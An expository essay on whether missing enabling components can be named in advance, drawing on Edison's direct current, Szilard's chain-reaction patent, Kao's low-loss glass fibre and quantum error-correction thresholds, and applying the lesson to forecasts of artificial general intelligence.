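# Whether missing enabling components can be identified before they arrive

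## What it means to identify a missing component

An enabling component is a part, material, method or ability without which a technology cannot work usefully. For more than a hundred years, the best rechargeable battery was the lead-acid battery, which held little energy for its size and charged slowly. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), in an account of research on bottlenecks in innovation, dates the end of that bottleneck to the 1970s. High-energy batteries later powered laptops, mobile devices and electric cars. Rechargeable batteries had existed long before then, but they performed too poorly for these uses. A component's threshold is the level of performance or cost it must reach before the whole technology becomes useful, and a component can remain below its threshold for generations.

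People waiting for a technology would like to know which component is missing, how good it must be and when it will arrive. Whether they can know this is partly a historical question, and it matters to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Forecasters who expect AGI late often think current systems lack some ability that nobody yet knows how to supply. Those who expect it soon tend to think few or no such abilities are missing.

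People disagree about whether AI still lacks components needed for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Long-term memory storage scored near zero, and the paper calls it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists more gaps, including self-monitoring, goal-directed autonomy, and learning and adaptation. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

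Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term used to belong to technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers one way to define it, taking as its reference point a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ enormously from one another and because human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This is a good objection to a mathematical definition, but a forecaster can use a rough comparison if they specify which people and which tasks. Otherwise, the claim that a component is missing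 is neither true nor false, because a component can only be missing relative to some task.

### Function, threshold, route and date

Someone who says that a technology is waiting for a component may be telling us up to four things:

- the function, which is what the component must do;
- the threshold, which is how well or how cheaply it must do it;
- the route, which is the material, design or method that will do it;
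- the date, which is when it will arrive.

These four criteria can be used to grade any forecast of a missing component, past or present. It is best to grade each one separately, because a forecast that meets one may not meet the next.

The function of a missing component is often easier to identify than the way to achieve it. Everyone who worked on plutonium-producing reactors in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, knew that a reactor needed cooling, but they disagreed about how to do it even with the work already under way. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, recounts that the engineers, especially those of the DuPont company, mostly favoured a gas, either helium or air. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, recommended water, which the project eventually adopted.

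Identifying a threshold takes a different kind of knowledge. To work out how much light a glass fibre can lose per kilometre and still be useful for telephony, you have to understand the telephone network as well as the glass. The date is different again, because it depends on money, effort and luck as well as on what is physically possible. The four don't have to be known in a fixed order. A forecaster might extend a trend line and get the date about right without knowing the route, and a laboratory might pursue the right route for years without knowing what performance is good enough.

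### Edison's one-mile limit

The historian Thomas Hughes gave the study of lagging components its best-known term, the reverse salient, which means the part of a system that lags and holds back the rest. In military use, a salient is a forward bulge in a battle line, and a reverse salient is a section that has fallen behind. Hughes said in a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, that he took the image from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. His simplest example there is the filament of the electric lamp. Nobody could develop the whole lighting system until filaments lasted.

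His fuller example is the short range of Thomas Edison's direct current, in which the four marks are easy to tell apart. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in September 1882. It supplied direct current, which flows in only one direction, at 110 volts. Edison chose that voltage because higher voltages made the light less steady and shocks more severe, according to the 1992 article *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*. The low voltage limited how far he could deliver power. Delivering a power P at a voltage V takes a current I = P/V, and a wire of resistance R turns I²R of that power into heat. At a low voltage the current is large, so the supplier must either waste a lot of power or buy very thick copper wire. Beyond about a mile, the copper cost too much. Edison estimated that Manhattan below Central Park alone would need 36 stations, according to *AC vs. DC*,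 an article in the engineering history encyclopedia ETHW.

By the mid-1880s, it was therefore clear that the missing component had to carry electricity further without ruinous spending on copper. Edison's side responded with a three-wire system. Two generators in series supplied 220 volts between the outer wires, while each lamp still ran on 110 volts between an outer wire and a neutral middle wire. Doubling the voltage halves the current, so each wire can have four times the resistance, and a quarter of the copper, for the same loss. Three such wires use three-eighths as much copper as the original two, a saving of about 62%, which matches ETHW's figure. Accounts of the gain in range differ. According to ETHW, the service area grew from one square mile to three, while *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* puts the outer limit at about six miles. By either account, the system extended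 the range, but not as far as the growing utilities wanted.

Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, solved the problem. A transformer can raise its voltage at the power station and lower it again near the customer. Losses in a given wire fall with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts them to a hundredth. The first commercial transformers appeared in Europe in the 1880s. George Westinghouse's company made its first installation at Buffalo in 1886, and Sebastian Ferranti built a station at Deptford, near London, to transmit at 10,000 volts. Edison fought the new system hard, partly because he feared it was unsafe. He gets credit on the four-mark scale for identifying the function but not the route.

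The engineers who backed alternating current were better at predicting the route than the timing. In the 1890s many of them were certain that direct current would soon be gone, but it remained strong in commercial supply until the First World War. The New York Edison Company did not begin converting its network until 1928, and Manhattan's last direct-current customer kept the service until 2007. Strictly speaking, the engineers misjudged the date of adoption, since the transformer had already arrived. The date a component arrives is easy to confuse with the date it is widely adopted, and in this case the two were decades apart.

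### How a reverse salient differs from a bottleneck

Hughes disliked the word "bottleneck", which he found too rigid and simple for something as irregular as a technological front. Dedehayir (2009), in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*, draws a more useful distinction between a bottleneck and a reverse salient, though he grants that many writers use the terms interchangeably. A bottleneck limits a system's output, but nobody needs to widen it if the output is satisfactory. It becomes a reverse salient when people want more from the system than the bottleneck allows. Edison's one-mile limit, for example, did little harm while electricity supply meant small pilot projects. It became the central problem once companies saw that they could make money only by serving larger areas, even though the wires had not got any worse.

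A forecaster's list of missing components always depends on what the AI is meant to do. An AI that forgets each conversation when it ends may have everything it needs to answer a single question, but lack something essential for replacing an employee who learns the work over a year.

The list of missing components also changes as engineers work through it, because progress in one part of a system can create a gap in another. Correctly identifying one missing component therefore doesn't guarantee that it is the last. Hughes describes how shipbuilders surrounded the magnetic compass with stray magnetic fields when they replaced wooden hulls with iron and put electric motors on board. Better guns made the problem worse, because at longer ranges a small error in the compass reading caused a large miss. Inventors noticed, and by the eve of the First World War several of them, including the American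 Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which takes its bearing from the earth's rotation. Carr's *Reverse salients* describes the general pattern, in which progress resumes when someone solves the problem and continues until the next reverse salient forms.

If electric power is a guide, people at the time quite often see which part is lagging. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) draws on Hughes's history to describe inventors and businesses as highly attuned to whatever blocked the next step, including obstacles outside the machinery. London in the early twentieth century had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system, and British engineers blamed laws that tied electricity supply to local government boundaries. But people who see an obstacle may still not see the way past it. Hughes distinguished in his interview between conservative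 inventors, who correct the weak points of an existing system, and radical ones, who build a new one. The people best placed to notice that direct current did not reach far enough had every reason to keep trying to fix it rather than replace it.

This record offers AI forecasters only limited comfort. Hughes's inventors were looking at systems that already ran and had customers who complained. A reverse salient, he said, "has to be behind something", but there is no agreed example of AGI in which an ability could lag. The nearest substitute is the uneven profile of present systems, which are strong in some domains and weak in others. This profile does show which abilities trail. In *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) propose measuring a reverse salient by the difference in performance between the lagging part and the more advanced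 ones. But that difference doesn't show whether an ability is good enough for AGI, since one that trails far behind the others might suffice and one level with them might still fall short.

### Four outcomes, and what counts as evidence

Once a technology has arrived or clearly failed to arrive, a claim about its missing component can turn out in four ways. In the first, the technology did need that component and became useful when the component reached its threshold. In the second, called a bypass, the technology succeeded without it. For example, someone might have thought that lighting Manhattan had to wait for a small, cheap power station that could be built dozens of times over, but the transformer made such a station unnecessary.

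A component may also have been needed without anyone having named it. Iron hulls and motors unintentionally caused trouble with the ship's compass, so a naval planner listing a future fleet's needs before those improvements came could easily have left out a new compass. This outcome is the hardest to establish because it depends on finding no record that anyone named the component, and a single forgotten memorandum can disprove it.

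Finally, there may have been no missing component. The technology may already have been adequate without people recognising it, or it may have needed only continued improvement of its existing parts. Huang and Brockman in effect assert this about AGI. The claim is hard to assess at the time, because a forecaster who can think of nothing missing may have overlooked something that everyone else has overlooked too. Even a test result may not settle it. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning state from one request to the next, as AGI Society reports. The lower score suggests that the model lacked an ability, but the higher one suggests that, for this test at least, much of what was missing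 lay in the software around the model.

For this grading, only a record made before a component arrived counts as evidence that someone named it in advance. Later testimony is close to worthless here because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been obvious once one knows it. The record can be a patent, a paper, a letter, a newspaper forecast or even a piece of equipment. A three-wire system, for example, is evidence that its builders had noticed that two wires do not reach far enough. Hughes's remark in 1985 about the filament does not prove that Edison had picked out durability as the obstacle before he found a lasting filament in 1879, but a notebook page from 1878 saying so would.

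The record must also name the missing component, not just predict the finished technology. Enthusiasts were predicting electricity from Niagara Falls before Edison had a working lamp, and the New York Sun promised cheap power for the whole region. They were eventually right, but a waterfall is of little use to a distant city without an economical way to transmit the power. A prediction that leaves this out doesn't identify the component's function, let alone the route to building it. Failed predictions must also be counted. Histories of invention mostly cover things that worked, so correct forecasts drawn from them would make foresight look far more common than it was.

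Current claims about AI have an advantage over the historical ones because they are already in dated print. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* records Sutton's view that large language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also considers catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a neural network learns new ones, "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. Both a missing function and a proposed method for achieving it are therefore on record before the component arrives. They could be right about the function and wrong about the method, as Edison was.

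## Whether an invention can be described before it exists

Sutton and Javed assume that people can say what a component must do before anyone has made it. A well-known argument in the philosophy of science seems to rule this out. Karl Popper published it in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which criticizes theories that claim to predict the course of history by finding its laws. Popper called such theories "historicism". Marxism was a main target, but the argument is general. It depends on the claim that nobody can foresee new knowledge, and a component that nobody yet knows how to make seems to be a clear example of new knowledge.

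### Popper's argument, premise by premise

McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps, of which three do most of the work:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

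Popper goes on to infer that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow finite resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land. Still, the conclusion follows only for the part of history that new knowledge affects, and Popper accepted this. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes passages from the preface in which he allows that an economic theory can predict what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough also notes that one premise is about human knowledge in general and the other is about scientific knowledge. The difference matters for inventions because an argument about scientific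 knowledge hardly applies to one like Edison's three-wire system, which took ingenuity but very little new science.

The argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of what people knew in 1957. Popper admitted that this is not a proof, but he said he had a formal one showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. It appeared in 1982 in his book *The Open Universe*, though according to a piece of the same name in the London Review of Books, the material had reached its published form by 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains how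 he extended the result from a single predictor to a whole society, which cannot scientifically predict its own future knowledge either.

McDonough traces the premise to Popper's broader belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. A clock behaves regularly, and when it goes wrong someone can find the faulty part, whereas clouds change shape without any obvious order. This belief is a poor ground for the premise, because in a cloudlike world all long-range prediction is difficult, and predicting knowledge is not especially so.

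Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* disputes the premise, arguing that Popper in effect defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and don't have now. By that definition, nobody has any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains such a question.

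This objection defeats the short version of Popper's argument, but it matters less than it may seem. The same article grants that people will probably discover a great deal that nobody has anticipated, and denies only that logic alone can establish this. A different weakness matters more for missing components. People can often predict which question they will answer without knowing the answer. An astronomer who doesn't yet know whether a comet will survive its pass around the sun may still be confident of knowing by the autumn, and that is a prediction about future knowledge.

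Popper's own account of prediction allows much of what a forecaster of components wants to say. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen." Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which human society does not. A forecaster who specifies a component's function and threshold is making a conditional prediction that the technology will work if someone makes a part that does this job this well. Predicting the date when the part will arrive is unconditional, and Popper denied that a trend can support such a prediction, since a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

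### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, a man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and his friend asks what a wheel is. He describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. Predicting the wheel required describing it, which amounted to inventing it. MacIntyre applies this reasoning to any invention or discovery that consists essentially of a radically new concept.

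MacIntyre had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social events lack the predictability that scientific explanation requires. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, arguing that if MacIntyre were right there could never be any social science. Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but thought the unpredictability was a symptom of the way people's interpretations of themselves help to make many human events what they are. If so, components should be easier to predict than revolutions, since how people see themselves may affect whether they buy an electric car but not how much energy its battery holds.

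The wheel example works because the speaker describes the wheel's parts. He could instead have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that six people now have to drag. His friend would have understood him, and both could have checked the prediction later, but neither would have invented anything. That prediction is a functional specification, which says what a component must do but not how to make it. The description of the rim, spokes and hub is part of a constructive specification, which says how to make the component. MacIntyre's argument rules out predicting a constructive specification of something radically new, because a complete one already is the invention, but it doesn't rule out predicting a functional specification.

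A Mises Wire article notes that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. The article sets this reply to Popper aside in favour of a more direct refutation, but the television example is more useful for the question of missing components because it shows that an early forecast can describe an invention without explaining how to build it.

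MacIntyre could answer that the man who asks for an easier way to move loads hasn't predicted the wheel, because a tame ox or a canal would serve equally well. He would be right that many different things can satisfy a functional specification, so a forecaster who offers only that should get credit for predicting the function but not how it would be achieved.

A forecaster can't get around MacIntyre's argument by calculating an invention in advance, because anyone who works through every step of a design already has the design. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses a comparable case where calculating ahead does work. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, households with only mild preferences about their neighbours sort themselves into segregated districts. No formula yields the final pattern, so one has to simulate every move. But a computer can finish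 before a real neighbourhood does, so Lohse counts the result as a genuine prediction.

Functional specifications are also limited to concepts that people already have. Before physicists had thought of the neutron, an uncharged particle in the atomic nucleus, nobody could have asked for an element that gives out neutrons. People could have asked for a way to release the energy in atoms, but they would have had very little idea where to look.

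### Szilard's search for an element

Leo Szilard stated the function of a missing component with unusual precision, then spent years looking for it in the wrong places. He was a refugee from Nazi Germany living in London in September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power by transmuting atoms were "the merest moonshine". In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls reading about the speech in the newspapers and thinking it over as he walked. While crossing Southampton Row, he realised that if some element split when it absorbed one neutron and released two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not see how to find such an element.

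Rutherford's pessimism was reasonable. The physicist Edward Teller, in an interview for Web of Stories, remembered him talking at length about how hard it is to bring two nuclei close together. Nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other. Szilard's scheme avoided that obstacle by using neutrons, which have no charge.

Accounts of the street crossing differ. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* puts it on the morning of 12 September, where Southampton Row meets Russell Square. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* puts it at the other end of Southampton Row, at High Holborn, but adds that the exact spot is unknown. Szilard didn't specify the day or the corner. More importantly, he told the story on tape in about 1960, long after the atomic bomb, so his account can't count as a record made in advance.

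Szilard's patent application for a nuclear chain reaction shows that an invention can be described before it exists. He began filing in Britain on 12 March 1934. In a passage he later quoted from that spring's application, he described chains made up of ordinary neutrons alone, which he wrote were possible only in a "metastable" element, one with enough mass to break into parts and release energy. The application also covered the critical size, the smallest amount of material in which the reaction can keep going. The final specification of 1935 is more muddled, because it omits the passage on pure neutron chains and wrongly treats a second, heavier kind of neutron as essential. Even so, Szilard had described the function in writing more than four years before anyone discovered uranium fission.

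H. G. Wells is a useful comparison to Szilard, who had read his novel *The World Set Free* in 1932. Wells wrote it in 1913. He described atomic energy and atomic bombs, and dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, which was right to within a few weeks, but only by luck. He had no way of knowing what would have to happen inside an atom, so he described the finished technology without identifying the missing component.

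### More than one neutron out for each neutron in

Szilard's threshold follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each neutron leads, on average, to k new neutrons that go on to cause the same reaction. After n rounds, one neutron has become kⁿ. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1 it grows. Teller works through the case where k is 2: about a thousand neutrons after ten rounds and a million after twenty. (He also suggests that fifty rounds would use up most of a chunk of material. That is too few, since a kilogram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and it takes roughly eighty doublings to reach that number.)

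However, k is smaller than the number of neutrons released, because some escape through the surface and other nuclei absorb some without releasing any more. If each reaction releases ν neutrons and a fraction p of them cause another reaction, then k = νp. If each reaction releases two neutrons, more than half of them must cause another reaction for k to exceed 1. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller fraction of neutrons escapes and p rises. This is why Szilard asked for a sufficiently large mass.

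Szilard was therefore right about the threshold for the element, but meeting it was not enough to build a reactor. In March 1939, experiments in New York and France showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson then tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium. The uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to conclude that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them it would not, because the water absorbed too many neutrons, and with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. The slowing material was now the reverse salient, the component holding back the rest of the system. Szilard's calculations that July suggested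 using graphite instead, and a graphite reactor sustained the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

### Beryllium, indium and the discovery of fission

Szilard's first candidate for the element was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could split into, so Szilard reasonably inferred that it could break apart and release energy. But the published mass of helium was wrong. On modern figures, the pieces weigh 9.0139 atomic mass units and beryllium 9.0122, so beryllium is stable. Because the pieces include two helium nuclei, an error of 0.0009 units in helium's mass, about one part in 4,400, is enough to reverse the result.

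He then wanted to test all ninety-two elements, and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to do it. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Later Szilard turned to indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. His experiments at Rochester, New York, in 1938 explained the extra forms without any splitting. He gave up, and on 21 December he wrote to ask the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, to withdraw it.

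That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner and reinstated the patent on the 26th. He remembered learning of fission before his letter reached the Admiralty, but this is hard to believe because Hahn and Strassmann's paper came out on 6 January, sixteen days after he sent the letter across the Atlantic.

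Szilard therefore fails on route, although he had written down the right element. His 1934 application gave uranium and thorium as examples of metastable elements, but his reason was that they emit alpha particles, as many other elements do, and he put his effort into beryllium and indium. He had no idea that a nucleus could break into two large pieces. He fails even more clearly on date, because he abandoned the search in the month fission was discovered. He can't have sped up the discovery by pointing others towards the goal, because he kept the chain-reaction patent secret, and it stayed secret until 1949.

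Once he knew about fission, Szilard saw almost immediately that the fragments would have excess neutrons. Fermi had thought of the same possibility independently and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn took one afternoon to establish that uranium emits neutrons. They used radium and a block of beryllium to produce slow neutrons, aimed them at uranium, and looked for fast ones coming out. Beryllium had been an earlier, mistaken candidate for the fuel, and Szilard had helped to show in the summer of 1934 that it gives off neutrons when exposed to radium.

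The experiment also suggests that Szilard might have found that uranium emits extra neutrons without knowing about fission, since a detector would have registered them anyway. Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without noticing, while looking for new radioactive substances, but Szilard's planned survey would have tested for the neutrons. It might still have failed if the source was too weak or the detector not good enough. But a functional specification can guide a search even when nobody could have written the constructive one, provided there is a list of candidates and a test to run on each.

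### New concepts and better numbers

Popper and MacIntyre are most persuasive about components that need a new concept. A component that needs an improvement in a known quantity is much easier to name, because people can already measure the quantity and say how much it has to change. Glass fibre that lost less light was a component of this kind, while the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, depended more on a new way of thinking. Szilard's element had features of both, because he could state its threshold as a number, but explaining why uranium met it required the concept of fission. He also could not have known in 1934 that physics lacked this concept, since his problem looked like one of testing ninety-two known elements until one worked.

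## Components named in advance with a threshold

Low-loss glass fibre is one of the clearest cases of a component that people specified, with a numerical threshold, before anyone could make it. In July 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at Standard Telecommunications Laboratories in Harlow, England, argued in *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies* that a glass fibre could carry telephone traffic on a beam of light if it lost no more than about 20 decibels per kilometre. Good glass at the time lost roughly 1,000 decibels per kilometre. In August 1970 a group at Corning Glass Works in New York State measured a fibre that met the target.

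### The 20-decibel target

A loss in decibels (dB) compares the power going into something with the power coming out:

loss in dB = 10 log₁₀(power in / power out)

Every 10 dB of loss cuts the light to a tenth, so a fibre that loses α dB/km leaves a fraction 10^(−αL/10) of the light after L kilometres. The light falls to 1% after 20 metres at 1,000 dB/km, and after a kilometre at 20 dB/km.

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Keck, in *Through a Glass Brightly*, his account of the work at Corning, describes the task as making glass 10⁹⁸ times more transparent, because a kilometre of the old glass would pass 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the light and a kilometre of the new glass 10⁻². In decibels per kilometre, the same task is a fiftyfold cut in loss. That sounds far more feasible and is closer to what the chemists had to do, since the light absorbed by impurities is roughly proportional to the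 amount of impurity.

The 20 dB/km threshold came from the needs of the telephone network, not from the properties of glass. Long cables need repeaters to boost the fading signal. Kanamori (2021), in *Transmission Loss of Optical Fibers; Achievements in Half a Century*, explains that at 20 dB/km a fibre could match the repeater spacing of the copper coaxial cable that telephone companies already used. According to Hecht, in *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision Of Charles Kao*, Alec Reeves, who first led STL's optical research, imagined optical amplifiers every 2 km. At 20 dB/km, one ten-thousandth of the light would reach the next amplifier.

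The 20 dB/km threshold was still partly a judgement. Kao and Hockham were thinking of routes of around 10 km between local telephone exchanges, and over that distance 20 dB/km adds up to 200 dB. A milliwatt of red light sent into such a route would emerge as about one photon every nine hours, so the route would need repeaters. Chynoweth, of Bell Labs, wrote in *The fiber lightguide* (1976) that people had "somewhat naively" thought 20 dB/km would be enough. He thought the real breakthrough was 1 or 2 dB/km, because that was the level that interested telephone system designers. At 2 dB/km, 1% of the light survives 10 km. The 1966 target was roughly the level at which fibre would equal copper, but a company that wanted no repeaters between exchanges needed fibre with a tenth of that loss per kilometre.

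### How clear glass could become

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T and by far the richest laboratory in the field, considered glass fibre and dropped it. A young scientist there, Ivan Kaminow, suggested sending light through fibres, and his manager, Rudolf Kompfner, asked how transparent the best available glass was. Kaminow found a loss of about 1 dB per metre in a standard handbook. Kompfner told him to forget it, and Bell Labs stayed with hollow waveguides, pipes that would carry the light through air or gas. IEEE Spectrum's *How Charles Kao Beat Bell Labs to the Fiber-Optic Revolution* (2016) attributes the difference to Kao asking how clear glass could be made rather than, like Kompfner, how clear it already was.

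Kompfner's decision was reasonable given the number he had. Nobody had needed to send light through more than a few metres of glass, so nobody had tried to make it much clearer, and he couldn't learn from the handbook whether it could be done.

*Sand from Centuries Past* (Kao, 2009) lists three causes of loss: absorption by the glass itself, absorption by impurities such as iron and copper, and scattering by tiny irregularities that freeze into the glass as it cools. Purification can remove only the impurities. Harold Rawson, a glass specialist at the University of Sheffield, told Kao that it should bring absorption below 20 dB/km. The French glass researcher Aniuta Winter estimated that scattering would add less than 5 dB/km, and a 1956 paper by Robert Maurer of Corning implied about 1 dB/km at a wavelength of one micron.

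The target of 20 dB/km was well above the minimum loss physically possible. Iron impurities were known to account for most of the difference between existing glass and the target, and they could be removed. Kao and Hockham therefore wrote that glass with a loss of about 20 dB/km was foreseeable if the iron fell to one part per million, and called the material problem "difficult but not impossible to solve".

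Kao and Hockham somewhat underestimated the floor for scattering loss, but it was still well below 20 dB/km. Scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. Kanamori's figures for a standard modern fibre give about 0.9 dB/km at 1 micron, 5.8 at 0.63 microns (red) and 0.16 at 1.55 microns (infrared). Kao and Hockham's forecast was for the red wavelength, where the floor was nearer 6 dB/km than 1. Engineers got much lower losses by moving to longer wavelengths, and a Japanese group reached 0.20 dB/km in 1979.

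People also disagreed about how clear glass already was. Kao's lecture gives a loss of 200 dB/km for the best glass of 1966, Keck gives about 1,000, and Chynoweth gives several thousand for some of the best optical glasses. Very clear glass was hard to measure because the samples were only about 20 cm long. At 20 dB/km, a piece that size absorbs just 0.1% of the light, and a trace of dirt could absorb as much. Kao's team built its own instruments and by 1969 had found a sample of fused silica (pure silicon dioxide glass) with a loss of about 5 dB/km. Hecht reports that this convinced many sceptics, and Bell Labs put more people on fibre. But when the Corning group submitted its results to a physics journal in 1970, a reviewer still found it hard to imagine that scattering alone could be below 20 dB/km, and the journal at first rejected the paper.

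Even when physics allows a low loss, engineers may not get near it. Charles Eaglesfield at STL calculated that a one-inch tube with a silvered interior would lose only 1.6 dB/km, but in experiments it lost more than 125 dB/km. Kao did better with glass, partly because his team could show that a real sample was already clear enough.

### Two kinds of glass, and a laser

The fibre could be made from ordinary optical glass or from fused silica. Ordinary optical glasses are mixtures of several oxides that melt at moderate temperatures. Their many compositions gave engineers plenty of choice for the core and for the cladding, the outer layer whose slightly lower refractive index keeps the light in. But these glasses contained a lot of impurities, and melting them in crucibles added more. Fused silica was already very pure, but it softens only at about 1,650°C. Its refractive index is also so low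 that a silica core needs an added ingredient to raise it, and that ingredient could bring back the light losses that the silica's purity had avoided.

Most laboratories, including Bell Labs and the British Post Office, set out to purify ordinary glass. Maurer, at Corning, chose silica instead. According to Hecht, in *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics*, Maurer had no evidence that silica was better, but his rivals had all taken the other route, so even a failure would teach him something they didn't know.

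About half the remaining loss came from the titanium the group had added to the core. The other half came from defects at the boundary between core and cladding, a source of loss that Keck says no publication had mentioned. To get rid of the defects, the group deposited the core glass directly on the inner wall of a tube instead of pushing a rod of it into the tube, and used the laboratory vacuum cleaner to suck the glass soot through. On 7 August 1970 Keck measured 17 dB/km in a 29-metre length of fibre. Two weeks later, a 210-metre length measured 16.9 dB/km. The heat treatment made these fibres too brittle to use. Corning did not have a practical fibre until June 1972, when one made with germanium instead of titanium achieved 4 dB/km.

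A useful system also needed a light source small and durable enough to sit in a telephone exchange. Kao had been pressing STL's laser group for a semiconductor laser that would work at room temperature. In 1970, a few months before Corning announced its fibre, Zhores Alferov's laboratory in Leningrad demonstrated one that ran continuously. Bell Labs then spent years making such lasers last longer. The first commercial-scale systems followed in 1976, and the microwave waveguides the industry had expected to install never entered service.

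Kao and Hockham did well at identifying the component's function and threshold. The journal received their manuscript on 24 November 1965, according to Optical Fibre History's *How the fibre communications revolution began*, nearly five years before Keck's measurement. They were partly right about how to reach the threshold. They specified a clad glass fibre and the removal of iron, but not fused silica with an added ingredient in the core, or how to make it. They also didn't say when such a fibre would arrive.

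They probably also hastened the fibre's arrival by naming it. Kao toured laboratories to raise interest, and in June 1966 a Corning scientist returned from Britain with a request for a fibre with a loss below 20 dB/km. Keck remembers the request as coming from the military, while Hecht traces the idea to the Post Office. Szilard's patent could not have had this effect because it was secret.

### A threshold for quantum computers

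Researchers also set a numerical threshold for quantum error correction early, but they have kept revising it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 and are damaged by almost any disturbance. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. That would break RSA, a widely used encryption system that is secure only because factoring is hard. But the calculation takes billions of operations, and a quantum computer without error correction goes wrong after thousands.

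Preskill recalls in *Reliable Quantum Computers* that as late as mid-1995, physicists had no clear idea whether quantum error correction would work. Measuring a qubit can destroy what it holds, and an unknown quantum state provably can't be copied, which seems to rule out backups. Shor and Andrew Steane found a way around both problems by spreading one "logical" qubit over several physical ones. Steane's code uses seven, along with a method from ordinary computing in which three checks compare groups of bits without reading any bit individually. Together the checks have eight possible outcomes, one for "no error" and one for each of the seven bits that could have flipped.

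The checks can go wrong, however, so a code can add more errors than it removes. The threshold theorem of 1996 gives the condition for avoiding this. Suppose a code repairs any single error, so that a block fails only when two errors occur together. If each operation goes wrong with probability p, the block fails with probability of about cp², where c depends on how many pairs of errors can cause a failure. This is an improvement only if p is below 1/c, the code's threshold. One can then encode the encoded qubits again. With c = 1,000, repeated encoding reduces an error rate of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, then 10⁻⁷, then 10⁻¹¹, but it raises a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ to 4 × 10⁻³ and then 1.6 × 10⁻².

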